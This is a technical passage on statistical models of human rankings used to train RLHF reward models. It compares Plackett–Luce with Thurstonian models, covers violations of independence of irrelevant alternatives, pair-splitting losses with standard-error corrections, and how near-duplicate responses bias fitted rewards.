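We can measure the effect of the error distribution by fixing the pairwise probabilities and comparing what each model predicts for larger sets. Suppose A beats each of two equally good rivals, B and C, 90% of the time. Plackett–Luce gives A a weight of 9 and each rival a weight of 1, so A ranks first of the three with probability 9/11, or 0.818.

For Case V, let each error have a standard deviation of 1. A 90% chance of winning then requires a reward gap of 1.282 × √2 = 1.812. If A's error is t, each rival falls below A with probability Φ(t + 1.812), so

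$$P(A \text{ first}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(t)\,\Phi(t + 1.812)^2\, dt = 0.832$$

where φ is the normal density. The two predictions differ by 1.4 percentage points. Even with exact knowledge of the pairwise probabilities, it would take about 2,800 people choosing among the same three responses for a difference this small to reach two standard errors.

The next table extends the calculation to larger sets and adds a model in which the rivals' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another but are uncorrelated with A's. All three models have the same pairwise probabilities, with A beating each rival 90% of the time and any two rivals evenly matched.

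| Equally good rivals | Plackett–Luce | Case V | Normal, rivals correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.8% | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 78.2% | 85.0% |
| 8 | 52.9% | 63.3% | 80.5% |

For three or four responses, switching to normal errors alone changes little. With nine, the difference grows to ten percentage points, which is too large to ignore when combining pairwise comparisons with top choices from large sets. But when all the data come from sets of one size, fitting can remove much of this difference by adjusting the rewards. For example, Plackett–Luce also puts A first 63.3% of the time if A's pairwise win rate is 93.2% instead of 90%.

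Correlation has a larger effect than the change from Gumbel to normal errors in every row. It also lets a model represent B competing more directly with C than with A, which Plackett–Luce and Case V cannot do because they have one reward per response and no parameter for resemblance. Correlation is therefore the main argument for using a Thurstonian model for small response sets. The correlations must be unequal, because with equal variances a correlation common to every pair only rescales the rewards.

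Unequal variances can also violate IIA. In the earlier Case III example, the most variable of three evenly matched responses came first 39.8% of the time, compared with 1/3 under IIA. Evans and colleagues note that their proof also works for other symmetric error distributions, so this effect doesn't depend on normality either.

### Ranking from the bottom up

If annotators rank responses through a series of independent picks, the probability of a given final order can depend on whether they start with the best response or the worst. Yellott calls a model reversible if it can give each ranking the same probability in both directions.

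With the earlier weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, top-down Plackett–Luce places C last with probability 8/21 + 8/35, or 0.610. A bottom-up version with the same pairwise probabilities picks the worst response first, using the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1. It places C last with probability 1/1.75, or 0.571.

| Model | A first | C last |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down Plackett–Luce | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Case V | 58.0% | 58.0% |
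| Bottom-up Plackett–Luce | 61.0% | 57.1% |

Luce discovered the conflict in 1959. The proof showed that if people pick the response with the highest utility as best and the one with the lowest as worst, both kinds of choice can't satisfy the choice axiom unless all the responses are equally good. Block and Marschak extended this in 1960 to a theorem about rankings. We can see why by calculating the probability of the order i, j, k in each direction. Setting the two expressions equal and simplifying gives

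$$w_j^2 = w_i\, w_k$$

so the directions agree only if the middle response's weight is the geometric mean of the other two. The weights 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition for the order A, B, C, which has probability 38.1% either way. But a reversible model needs agreement on every order, and that is possible only if all the weights are equal.

Yellott traces the conflict to the shape of the Gumbel distribution. Picking the lowest of several utilities is the same as picking the highest after changing the sign of each one. The sign change turns Gumbel errors into reverse Gumbel errors, which by the 1977 theorem can't produce Luce's choice rule for three responses. Bottom-up Plackett–Luce is therefore the random utility model with reverse Gumbel errors.

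Normal models are reversible because the normal distribution is symmetric. If the errors are jointly normal with mean zero, changing all their signs leaves their joint distribution the same, whatever their variances and correlations. Any model with independent, identically distributed symmetric errors is also reversible. Some asymmetric error distributions give models that are reversible up to a certain number of responses, but never for every number.

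In a computer search by Yellott, the two directions never differed by more than 0.05 in the probability of any one ranking of three responses. The 1980 paper describes a difference of that size as practically impossible to detect in an experiment. That seems too pessimistic for large datasets. With known pairwise probabilities, about 630 rankings of the same three responses would separate 0.610 from 0.571 by two standard errors. The difference is much bigger when more responses are ranked. In the earlier example with eight equal rivals, A comes first 52.9% of the time under top-down Plackett–Luce and 74.6% under the bottom-up version.

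A developer who fits Plackett–Luce also assumes that annotators build their rankings from the top down. The bottom-up version might better fit an annotator who starts by setting aside the worst answers. Whether people judge the lower places more carelessly is a separate, empirical question.

Yellott describes a way for both best and worst choices to satisfy Luce's axiom. When looking for the worst response, the annotator could reverse only the sign of the rewards and form new impressions with ordinary Gumbel errors, as if judging how bad each response is. Best choices then follow a softmax with weights w, and worst choices follow one with weights 1/w. But the two kinds of choice no longer come from one set of utilities, so ranking from the top and ranking from the bottom become different tasks.

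### Logit models without IIA

Developers can drop IIA without switching to normal errors, because economists and statisticians have extended the logit model in several ways that allow some responses to be closer substitutes than others.

Nested logit sorts the responses into groups, or nests, and lets errors within a nest be correlated. The probability of choosing response i from nest N is the probability of choosing the nest times the probability of choosing i within it:

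$$P(i) = \frac{\big(\sum_{j \in N} w_j^{1/\lambda}\big)^{\lambda}}{\sum_{M} \big(\sum_{j \in M} w_j^{1/\lambda}\big)^{\lambda}} \times \frac{w_i^{1/\lambda}}{\sum_{j \in N} w_j^{1/\lambda}}$$

M runs over all the nests, and λ is between 0 and 1. Errors within a nest have correlation 1 − λ², and errors in different nests are independent. When λ = 1, the model is the ordinary softmax.

We can use nested logit to check whether the effect of correlation depends on normal errors. We put A in one nest and its rivals in another, with a correlation of 0.8 as before, so λ is about 0.447. A still wins 90% of pairwise comparisons with each rival. A comes first against two rivals with probability 9/(9 + 2^0.447), or 86.8%, compared with 86.9% in the normal model. The figures are 84.6% and 85.0% against three rivals, and 78.0% and 80.5% against eight. In this example, the two models' results are much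 closer once both include the same correlation.

The main drawback is that someone has to choose the nests. When every prompt has new responses, a program would have to group them, and a response might share its facts with one response and its tone with another. IIA still holds within each nest, and the formula covers only top choices. For full rankings of more than three responses, one can average Plackett–Luce probabilities over a hidden error shared by the responses in each nest. Applying the nested formula again after each pick is simpler but gives a different ranking model.

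Mixed logit is the top-choice counterpart of the Plackett–Luce mixtures described earlier. Each person chooses by softmax with their own rewards, and the overall probability is an average over people:

$$P(i \mid S) = E_z\!\left[\frac{e^{r_i(z)}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j(z)}}\right]$$

where z stands for the type of annotator. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, use Plackett–Luce mixtures to describe users with conflicting tastes. They prove that a language model offering k candidates, from which the user picks a favourite, can match or beat any rival offering one response at least k/(k+1) of the time, or 80% for four candidates. Their theory therefore doesn't need one reward function that everyone shares.

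Xu and colleagues describe the same kind of model and state that its choices satisfy IIA, but in general they do so only if there is a single type of annotator. Suppose half the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and a response set has one short answer and two long ones. The first group gives the short answer a weight of 9 and each long answer a weight of 1, and the second group does the reverse. The short answer then wins half its comparisons with either long one. When annotators choose among all three, the first group picks the short answer 9/11 of the time and the second group picks it 1/19 of the time, which averages to 43.5%. Under IIA, the even pairwise results would imply 33.3%.

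Picks aren't independent in the mixture either, because the first pick is evidence of the annotator's taste. If the annotator picks a long answer first, there is an 84% chance that they belong to the group that likes long answers. The other long answer then beats the short one 77% of the time, compared with 50% in a direct comparison. Once we know the annotator's group, their picks are independent.

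Mixed logit can approximate any Thurstonian model as closely as we like. To do this, we treat each possible draw of the normal utilities as a separate type of annotator, multiply those utilities by a large number, and use the results as rewards in the softmax. But mixed logit is hard to estimate. A finite mixture needs rewards for every type, and its log-likelihood is generally not concave in the rewards, so training can settle on a poor local maximum. A continuous mixture requires an integral, usually estimated by simulation, and taking the logarithm of that estimate introduces the same bias as with GHK. As with annotator factors, it helps to know which rankings came from the same person.

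Context-dependent repeated selection takes another approach. It keeps the top-down sequence of picks but lets each response's score depend on which others remain. If R is the remaining set, the next pick is i with probability

$$P(i \mid R) = \frac{\exp\!\big(r_i + \sum_{j \in R,\, j \neq i} c_{ij}\big)}{\sum_{k \in R} \exp\!\big(r_k + \sum_{j \in R,\, j \neq k} c_{kj}\big)}$$

The number c_ij measures how much j's presence raises or lowers i's appeal. If every c_ij is zero, the model reduces to Plackett–Luce. Otherwise it can violate IIA while keeping the picks independent, and the likelihood still has a simple formula without an integral.

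In the example with two rivals, suppose B and C each lose 0.39 points when both are present. A then comes first 86.9% of the time, as in the normal model with correlated errors, and still beats either rival 90% of the time in a direct comparison. But A finishes above B in 92.8% of the rankings of all three. In a random utility model, this figure would have to be 90%, to match the direct comparison.

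In a random utility model of three responses, independent picks imply IIA. A model with independent picks but without IIA therefore can't give each response a utility that stays the same when other responses leave the set. This makes its reward r_i harder to use in the later stage of RLHF, which usually requires scoring one response at a time. The model also has a separate effect c for each ordered pair of responses, so nine responses have 72 of them. A network could compute these effects from the texts of the two responses, but it would have to learn them from rankings in which many of them appear together.

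## Splitting a ranking into pairs

Top-down and bottom-up Plackett–Luce assign different probabilities to whole rankings, but with the right weights, their probabilities for each pair are the same. A developer who trains only on pairs therefore doesn't have to choose between them. InstructGPT's loss, for example, splits a ranking of nine responses into 36 pairs and adds up their logistic losses, as if 36 people had each judged one pair.

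Statisticians call such an objective a composite likelihood. It multiplies probabilities that are each correct for their own event, but ignores how the events depend on one another. For the responses A, B and C with weights 4, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C contains three pairs, with probabilities 2/3, 4/5 and 2/3. Their product is 16/45, or 35.6%, while Plackett–Luce gives the order a probability of 38.1%. The products for all six orders add up to only 37/45, and the two possible cycles account for the other 8/45.

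The pairs depend on each other because they share responses. If three responses are equally good, A beats C in half of all rankings but in two-thirds of the rankings where A beats B, since beating B suggests that the annotator overrated A. Two pairs with no response in common are independent if the errors are independent.

The estimates can still converge to the true rewards. Before dividing by the number of pairs, the gradient for response i is the number of responses it beat minus the expected number under the model. At the true rewards, each pair's contribution to this difference averages to zero, so the whole gradient does too, even when the pairs are dependent. The composite log-likelihood is concave, and with enough data only the true rewards satisfy this condition, up to an arbitrary added constant.

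Han and Xu describe the same condition in terms of places. The fitted rewards make each item's expected place equal its average observed place. In the example, the expected places are 1.53 for A, 2 for B and 2.47 for C. Han and Xu also prove that if people rank by Plackett–Luce, the version of the independent-pairs model closest to the true distribution has the true rewards.

This argument uses only the pair probabilities, so the split-pair loss is more robust than the full-ranking likelihood. Suppose annotators rank from the bottom up, with pair probabilities that match weights of 4, 2 and 1 for responses A, B and C. The split-pair loss recovers those weights. The top-down Plackett–Luce likelihood converges to about 3.7, 1.85 and 1, which gives A a 79% chance of beating C instead of 80%. The two losses also give different weights to polarising responses. In the earlier example, where half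 the annotators ranked one response first and half ranked it last, the full likelihood gave that response a weight of 0.78 and each of its rivals a weight of 1. The split-pair loss gives all three the same weight because each wins half its comparisons.

### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on shuffled pairs, it overfit within a single pass through the data. With nine responses, each appears in eight pairs, so one pass can use it in eight separate updates. They note that their reward models tended to overfit after one pass anyway, so repeating responses within a pass had the same effect.

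They solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. Each response then contributed to only one update per pass, and accuracy on held-out data improved considerably. But batching affects only the point at which the pairs are used in training. The pairs remain dependent, so any standard errors still need correcting.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a similar problem with reward models trained on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses. Each scientist rated up to five hypotheses. Some of the resulting pairs can be inferred from others, because if the first hypothesis beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must beat the third. When such pairs were included in training, accuracy was near 90% on the training data but below 60% on the test data. The paper attributes this gap to the inferable pairs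 and leaves some pairs out. Repeated updates on the same hypotheses may also have contributed, as they did for InstructGPT.

Leaving pairs out can bias the rewards. If a developer drops every pair whose order can be inferred from the others in a full ranking, only neighbours remain, and whether two responses are neighbours depends on how the annotator ranked them. In the Plackett–Luce example, A and C are neighbours in four of the six orders. A is ahead in 73% of the rankings where they are neighbours, but in 80% of all rankings. Training on neighbours alone would make the reward gaps too small, and collecting more rankings would not correct this. Keeping all the pairs from a ranking in one batch avoids repeated updates and does not introduce this bias.

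A prompt's responses don't always fit in one batch. *Cheems* (2025), which describes reward models for Chinese, keeps them together when possible and moves any excess to later batches. The full Plackett–Luce loss, however, needs the whole ranking on one device to compute its denominators. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore pack the longest rankings first, putting each into the fullest batch that still has room for it and cutting a ranking in two if no batch does. Under Plackett–Luce, each piece still has a valid likelihood, though training loses the comparisons between the pieces. In their experiments, grouping the data this way had little effect on performance.

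### What the full likelihood gains

If people really do rank by Plackett–Luce, the full likelihood uses the data more efficiently. Zhu and colleagues compare the two estimators under these conditions:

- The reward is a linear function θᵀφ(x, y) of d known features.
- The feature vector φ has length at most L, and the true θ has length at most B.
- The number of responses K is small and doesn't grow with the data.

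With n rankings and probability at least 1 − δ, they prove that the errors in θ are at most

$$\text{full: } C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{\gamma_K^2\, n}}, \qquad \text{split: } C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma_2^2\, n}}$$

C is a constant, and γ_K and γ_2 are positive numbers that shrink as L and B grow. The bounds take this form when the data's features vary in every direction that matters; otherwise they include a small extra term. Both bounds measure error mainly in the directions where the responses' features differ.

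The K⁴ makes the full likelihood look worse, by a factor of 81 in the error for nine responses. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof. Their result for large samples gives the variances themselves instead of upper bounds, and reverses the order:

$$\text{full: } \frac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{I}^{-1}, \qquad \text{split: } \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1} J H^{-1}$$

Here 𝓘 is the Fisher information in one ranking, which sets the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples. The split-pair loss for one ranking is the sum of the losses on its pairs. H is the average curvature of this loss, and J is the covariance matrix of its gradient. If the pairs were independent, J would equal H and the formula would reduce to H⁻¹/n.

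Zhu and colleagues tested this with 10 to 500 simulated rankings of either four or nine responses. They drew the features and the true θ from a three-dimensional normal distribution. Both estimators converged as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four.

We can calculate this advantage when all the responses are equally good and so have equal rewards. Each loss then gives one gradient for each place in the ranking. For three responses, the gradients from first place to last are 1, 0 and −1 for split pairs; 0.67, 0.17 and −0.83 for Plackett–Luce; and 0.85, 0 and −0.85 for Case V. The efficiency of splitting is the squared correlation between its gradients and those of the correct full likelihood.

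| Responses | Efficiency of splitting, Plackett–Luce | Efficiency of splitting, Case V | True standard error ÷ naive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | 100% | 1.15 |
| 4 | 93.9% | 99.8% | 1.29 |
| 9 | 87.5% | 98.9% | 1.83 |

Under Plackett–Luce, the split-pair loss needs about 6% more rankings of four responses, or 14% more rankings of nine, to match the full likelihood. Under Case V it needs almost no extra rankings, because the ideal gradients are nearly evenly spaced from first place to last, like the split-pair gradients. These percentages change when the responses differ in quality.

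For a reward model, a 14% loss of efficiency may matter less than overfitting or careless annotation. More rankings can also make up for that loss, but they can't remove the bias that the full likelihood has when its ranking model is wrong.

### Correcting the standard errors

The last column of the table shows what happens if someone feeds the pairs to ordinary software, which treats them as independent. For equally good responses, the correction has a simple derivation. Each response takes part in K−1 pairs, and the outcomes of any two of these have a correlation of 1/3. This multiplies the variance of its number of wins by

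$$1 + \frac{K-2}{3} = \frac{K+1}{3}$$

For nine responses the factor is 10/3, so the true standard errors are √(10/3) ≈ 1.83 times the naive ones. The 36 pairs contain only as much information as 10.8 independent pairs. The factor is the same for Plackett–Luce and Case V because both make all orders equally likely when the rewards are equal.

In general, the correction uses H⁻¹JH⁻¹, which statisticians call the sandwich estimator because J lies between two copies of H⁻¹. To estimate it:

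1. Compute the gradient of each pair's loss at the fitted parameters.
2. Add up the gradients within each ranking.
3. Multiply each ranking's total by its own transpose, and average the resulting matrices to get J.
4. Average the second derivatives over the rankings to get H.
5. Compute H⁻¹JH⁻¹ and divide it by the number of rankings.

The second step accounts for the dependence. If annotators have lasting differences in taste, rankings by the same person are dependent too, and the totals should be per annotator instead. InstructGPT had only about 40 contractors, which is a small number for estimating J reliably. Nobody can invert H for billions of parameters, so a developer would compute these errors for the last layer only, or retrain the model on random resamples of whole rankings.

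Significance tests also need to keep each ranking whole. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) tests whether two groups of people have different preferences by repeatedly reassigning the data between the groups at random. The test moves whole rankings because moving pairs separately would break the dependence within each ranking. It found significant differences by age, gender and region in rankings of sushi.

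For some of their other results, Rastogi and colleagues avoid the dependence by using only pairs with no responses in common. Under Plackett–Luce these pairs are independent, so the ordinary formulas apply. But a ranking of nine responses gives only four such pairs, while all 36 pairs together are equivalent to 10.8 independent ones. For most purposes it is better to keep all the pairs and correct the standard errors.

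When rankings are split into training and test data, all the pairs from one prompt should go into the same set. If A over B and B over C are in the training data, then A over C is a poor test of whether the model can judge new responses.

Dependence between pairs also affects how much weight a long ranking should get. When the responses are about equally good, the most efficient weighting for each pair from a ranking of K responses is proportional to 1/(K+1). A ranking of nine responses then counts three times as much as a ranking of four. InstructGPT's loss divides by the number of pairs, so it counts both rankings equally, while a plain sum would count the longer one six times as much. All three weightings give consistent estimates if the model is correct, because the weights depend only on K.

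### Case V without the integral

A developer can also fit normal errors by splitting rankings into pairs. Zhao and Xia prove that giving equal weight to all the pairs from complete rankings is consistent for Plackett–Luce and for a class of models with independent, symmetric errors, including Case V. To fit Case V, one only has to replace the logistic function in InstructGPT's loss with the normal curve:

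$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i \succ j} \log \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_\theta(x, y_i) - r_\theta(x, y_j)}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The sum runs over all pairs in which the annotator ranked i above j. A ranking of nine responses requires 36 values of Φ, whereas the recursion for the full Case V likelihood takes about 9,000 steps. The sum involves no multidimensional integral or simulation, so taking the logarithm introduces no bias.

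Zhao and Xia tested the method on simulated rankings of ten items with normal errors of variance 1 and true means between 0 and 5. On average over 50,000 trials, it was more accurate and faster than an earlier method that also splits rankings into pairs but fits them by the generalized method of moments. They didn't compare it with the full normal likelihood.

Their experiments with Plackett–Luce showed a trade-off between accuracy and speed. Two rounds of an algorithm for the full likelihood gave the most accurate estimates on large datasets but took the longest. A fast way of splitting with weights was the least accurate. Adding a second round that gave more weight to items with similar rewards produced intermediate accuracy and running time.

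Switching between the logistic and normal curves in a split-pair loss usually changes little, because the two nearly coincide on a common scale. The losses differ more on surprising judgements. If the reward model scores the annotator's preferred response 6 points below the other one and s√2 = 1.702, the normal loss pushes the two rewards together about 2.2 times as hard as the logistic loss, whose gradient can never exceed 1. A careless click can therefore have more influence under the normal loss.

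Zhao and Xia prove that a consistent splitting method for Plackett–Luce may give different weights to different places, provided that each place has the same weight in its comparisons with all the places below it. Equal weights meet this condition, and so does comparing the winner with every other response and dropping the remaining pairs. Using only the winner's comparisons works because the odds that response A rather than response C comes first are the same as the odds that A beats C.

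For Case V and similar symmetric models, weighting every place equally is the only consistent choice. In the earlier example with three responses, Case V puts A first 58.0% of the time and C first 12.9% of the time. If we keep only the pairs that include the winner, A beats C in 81.8% of their pairs, although the true figure is 79.3%. We can therefore use the split-pair loss on rankings with normal errors, but only if annotators rank every response.

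### Partial rankings and ties

With partial rankings, the order itself can determine which pairs end up in the data. Suppose annotators see A, B and C, with weights 4, 2 and 1, and mark only the worst one. If they mark C, the data contain A over C and B over C, but no comparison of A and B. Under Plackett–Luce, C comes last with probability 64/105 and A with probability 11/105. The pairs between A and C therefore favour A 64/75 of the time, or 85.3%, although the true probability that A ranks above C is 80%. More data would not correct this bias, but would make the developer more confident in the biased estimate.

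*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) explains when this bias occurs under Plackett–Luce. A response is a separator if the partial ranking shows which responses rank above it and which rank below it, and at least one ranks below it. Pairs that compare a separator with the responses below it are safe to use if all the pairs for that separator have the same weight. Other pairs generally make the estimates inconsistent. If annotators mark only the worst of three responses, there is no separator, so none of the pairs are safe.

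When people rank only the best three of nine responses, splitting the ranking into pairs does not bias Plackett–Luce estimates. Each of the top three is a separator, and together they give 8 + 7 + 6 = 21 usable pairs. Under Case V, the same 21 pairs give biased estimates because pairs are weighted unequally across places, with zero weight for pairs among the six unranked responses.

Khetan and Oh also derive the best weights for the usable pairs. Each comparison for a separator in place k of K gets a weight of 1/(K−k). With nine responses, the winner's eight pairs have a weight of 1/8 each, and the runner-up's seven have 1/7 each. Each pick then counts once, much as it does in the Plackett–Luce likelihood. In simulations where annotators ranked the top of a 128-item list, these weights matched the accuracy of the full likelihood and beat equal weights. For complete rankings of nine equally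 good responses, they raise the efficiency of splitting from 87.5% to 96.8%. However, the weighted estimates are no longer consistent if the errors are normal.

How much unsafe pairs harm the estimates depends on the amount of data. Khetan and Oh ran a simulation in which each ranking of 128 items had eight separators at random positions, and compared their method with one that used the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The random pairs gave inconsistent estimates. With few rankings, though, an inconsistent method can have a smaller total error because its estimates vary less.

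An exact likelihood avoids the problem, but it has to add up the probabilities of every complete order that fits the partial ranking. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, point out that this can take a factorial number of terms. They propose a compromise that compares whole groups instead of pairs and limits the size of the groups to control computation. For response sets, the exact calculation is usually feasible. If an annotator sorts nine responses into three tiers of three, Plackett–Luce needs six terms for the order within the top tier, six for the middle tier and none for the bottom tier.

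InstructGPT's training dropped tied pairs and weighted all the others equally, which raises the same issue. If a tie hides a strict order, this is the method that Khetan and Oh warn about. *Cheems* raises a related question because it trains with a Bradley–Terry loss on responses whose known preferences form only a partial chain. The size of any bias depends on why pairs are missing, and pairs missing at random cause no bias.

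For InstructGPT, the most likely effect is to stretch the scale of the reward. Suppose annotators call two responses tied whenever their utilities are within 1 of each other. With Gumbel errors, they would tie A and C 32% of the time and prefer A in 87.6% of the remaining judgements, instead of 80%. Fitting the remaining judgements gives a reward gap of 1.96, while the true gap is 1.39. Gaps close to zero grow by 46% and a gap of 3 grows by 30%, but the order of the rewards stays the same. This could matter later in RLHF, because larger gaps weaken the penalty for drifting from the reference model relative to the reward.

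### What pairs reveal about the covariance matrix

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses little accuracy under Case V because the covariance matrix Σ is fixed. When Σ is unknown, splitting discards much more information. Each pair's probability depends on Σ only through s_ij, the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, so pairs determine only the ratio of each reward gap to its s_ij. Nine responses give 36 such ratios, too few to determine the 43 unknowns in the rewards and Σ.

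Pairs can still show that Case V is wrong. If A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time, each reward gap is about one standard deviation. Under Case V the gaps add up to two, so A should beat C 97.7% of the time. If A beats C only 92% of the time, the standard deviations of the three differences can't all be equal. The difference between A and C might be noisier than the other two, but many other combinations of standard deviations and reward gaps fit equally well. With nine responses, 36 pair probabilities minus eight reward differences leave 28 ways to check Case V, fewer than the 35 covariance parameters.

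Rastogi and colleagues point out more generally, without assuming normal errors, that two different ranking distributions can have all the same pairwise probabilities. Suppose two responses are evenly matched. A third response wins half its comparisons with each of them if it always comes second, but also if it comes first half the time and last half the time. A split-pair loss can't distinguish these two patterns, because it depends only on how often each response beats each of the others. It therefore misses evidence that one response's utility is more variable.

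A model that computes Σ from the text has fewer unknowns. For example, the same two-parameter kernel applies to every prompt, so a developer could estimate it from thousands of response sets. Even so, when annotators split evenly on a pair, the two responses might be equally good, or they might be very different and annotators disagree about which is better. Telling these cases apart requires assumptions in the kernel or the reward model.

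Splitting rankings into triples instead of pairs would keep much more of this information. The objective would be the product of the probabilities of all the three-response rankings contained in the complete ranking. Each probability is correct under the model, so the true parameters still make the average gradient zero. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' theorem implies that triples determine the rewards and covariances, apart from the arbitrary shift and scale. Nine responses contain 84 triples, and each needs only a two-dimensional normal integral. The triples overlap even more than the pairs, so their standard errors would need the same sandwich correction.

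## Near-duplicate responses in the same set

Xu and colleagues use an example about pets to show what is wrong with independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A language model is asked to guess a person's favourite pet, and the three responses are "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so when people see only "dog" and "cat", each wins half the time. Under IIA, the two must remain equally likely to come first when "feline" is added. Since "feline" is as good as "cat", each response then comes first a third of the time. But adding a synonym for "cat" shouldn't change how many people prefer dogs, so "dog" should still come first half the time, with the two cat responses sharing the other half. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues note that Gerard Debreu made the same objection in 1960 with an example about red and blue buses.

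A Thurstonian model can represent this with correlated errors. Let the three rewards be equal and every error have variance 1. The errors of "cat" and "feline" have correlation ρ, and the error of "dog" is independent of both. "Dog" comes first if it beats both rivals. Its two leads over them each have variance 2 and have covariance 1 + ρ, so their correlation is (1 + ρ)/2. The arcsine formula for three responses then gives

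$$P(\text{dog first}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1+\rho}{2}\right)$$

| Correlation between "cat" and "feline" | "Dog" comes first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 38.5% |
| 0.8 | 42.8% |
| 0.99 | 48.4% |
| 1 | 50% |

The probability approaches one half slowly, because the shortfall is roughly √(1−ρ)/(2π). Even a little independent noise in how people judge the two wordings therefore lowers the probability noticeably. "Dog" comes last as often as it comes first. At ρ = 0.8 it comes second only 14% of the time, whereas Plackett–Luce with equal rewards predicts 33%.

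### An experiment with four answers

Xu and colleagues tested whether near-duplicates could mislead an actual reward model. They sampled answers to the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5, whose answers tended to be brief, and GPT-4, whose answers tended to be more detailed. They used two training sets of 800 queries each. In the first, each query had one answer from each model. In the second, each query had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

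GPT-4 was also the annotator. It was instructed to choose an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of queries, whether the set contained one such answer or three. The reward model, built on Google's small PaLM 2 XXS, was trained on these choices with the softmax loss.

The test used 1,000 new pairs, each with one answer from each model. After training on pairs, the reward model chose the annotator's favourite about 70% of the time. After training on sets of four, it chose the favourite less than 50% of the time and tended to give the GPT-3.5 answer the higher score.

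The reversal occurs because three similar GPT-4 answers split 70% of the picks, getting about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The softmax fits these shares by giving each GPT-4 answer 0.78 times the weight of the GPT-3.5 answer. It therefore predicts that a GPT-4 answer would win 44% of direct comparisons against the GPT-3.5 answer, although the true figure is 70%.

The experiment used simulated judges and one prompt, though Xu and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results. It also recorded only the annotator's top choice among the four answers, not a full ranking, so the result doesn't show what a model trained with a full-ranking likelihood would have learned.

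Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result for a population with two types of people. Each type likes one category of response and is indifferent between responses within it. A language model generates the K responses in each set independently, and each belongs to category 1 with probability ζ. For K of at least 3 and enough data, the softmax fit ranks category 1 below category 2 whenever the share of people who prefer category 1 is less than

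$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}$$

F(ζ) is the average share of category 1 responses in sets that contain both categories. If 80% of generated responses belong to category 1, that category needs the support of 60% of people with sets of three, 66% with sets of four and 77% with sets of nine. With pairs, the threshold is 50%, as expected. Below the threshold, a language model trained on these rewards produces almost only category 2 responses as the data grow, and DPO fails in the same way. This failure is therefore more likely when the model already writes mostly what people want.

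Some training methods have trouble with duplicates even when people judge only pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the diversity of people's preferences, uses the log-probability of a response as its reward. If there are two categories of response and 60% of people prefer category 1, each category 1 response should become 1.5 times as likely as each category 2 response. But if category 1 has 10 equivalent responses and category 2 has 100, category 1 gets only 13% of the total probability (15/115). Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

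### Three estimates from the same people

Full rankings lead to a different error. Xu and colleagues consider three responses, where 60% of people like y₁ and y₂ equally and the other 40% prefer y₃. They calculate that y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the top choices of 30%, 30% and 40% of people. We can extend the example to full rankings by assuming that people order y₁ and y₂ at random. The rankings y₁, y₂, y₃ and y₂, y₁, y₃ then have probability 30% each, and the two rankings that begin with y₃ have probability 20% each.

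Let p be the share of people who prefer the duplicated responses, and let w be the weight of y₁ and of y₂ when y₃ has weight 1. Apart from a constant, the average Plackett–Luce log-likelihood of a full ranking is

$$\ell(w) = 2p\log w - \log(2w+1) - p\log(w+1)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$2p = \frac{2w}{2w+1} + \frac{p\,w}{w+1}$$

For p = 0.6, the solution is w = 2. At p = 4/9 it is w = 1, so the duplicated responses score higher than y₃ when their support p is above 4/9.

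| Plackett–Luce rewards fitted to | Weight of y₁ relative to y₃ | Predicted chance that y₁ beats y₃ | Support that y₁ needs to outscore y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choices | 0.75 | 43% | 66.7% |
| Full rankings | 2.0 | 67% | 44.4% |
| Split pairs | 1.5 | 60% | 50% |

The true chance that y₁ beats y₃ is 60%, so only the estimate from split pairs is correct. Estimates from top choices are too low for the duplicates because y₁ and y₂ split their supporters' votes. Full rankings lead to overestimates because of the second pick. When someone prefers y₁ and y₂, y₃ loses both the first and second picks, and Plackett–Luce counts these as two independent defeats. When someone prefers y₃, it wins only the first pick, because the second is between the duplicates.

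For "dog", "cat" and "feline", with people evenly split, full rankings give "cat" 1.28 times the weight of "dog". The fitted model then predicts that "cat" beats "dog" 56% of the time. More duplicates make both errors larger:

| Number of duplicates, against one other response | Support needed, top choices | Support needed, full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 40.9% |
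| 8 | 88.9% | 32.7% |

In the Oppenheimer experiment, the three duplicate answers from GPT-4 had 70% support, just short of the 75% they needed to rank ahead. If the annotator had ranked all four answers and was indifferent between the GPT-4 ones, the full likelihood would have put the GPT-4 answers ahead but overstated their lead, predicting that they win 80% of direct comparisons instead of 70%.

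Normal errors remove part of the problem even when they are uncorrelated. Case V treats the top and bottom of a ranking alike, so if people are evenly split between the duplicates and the other response, fitting it to full rankings gives them all equal rewards, however many duplicates there are. If 60% of people prefer the two duplicates, Case V fitted to full rankings predicts that y₁ beats y₃ 61% of the time. But if it is fitted only to top choices, it predicts 44%, almost the same as Plackett–Luce.

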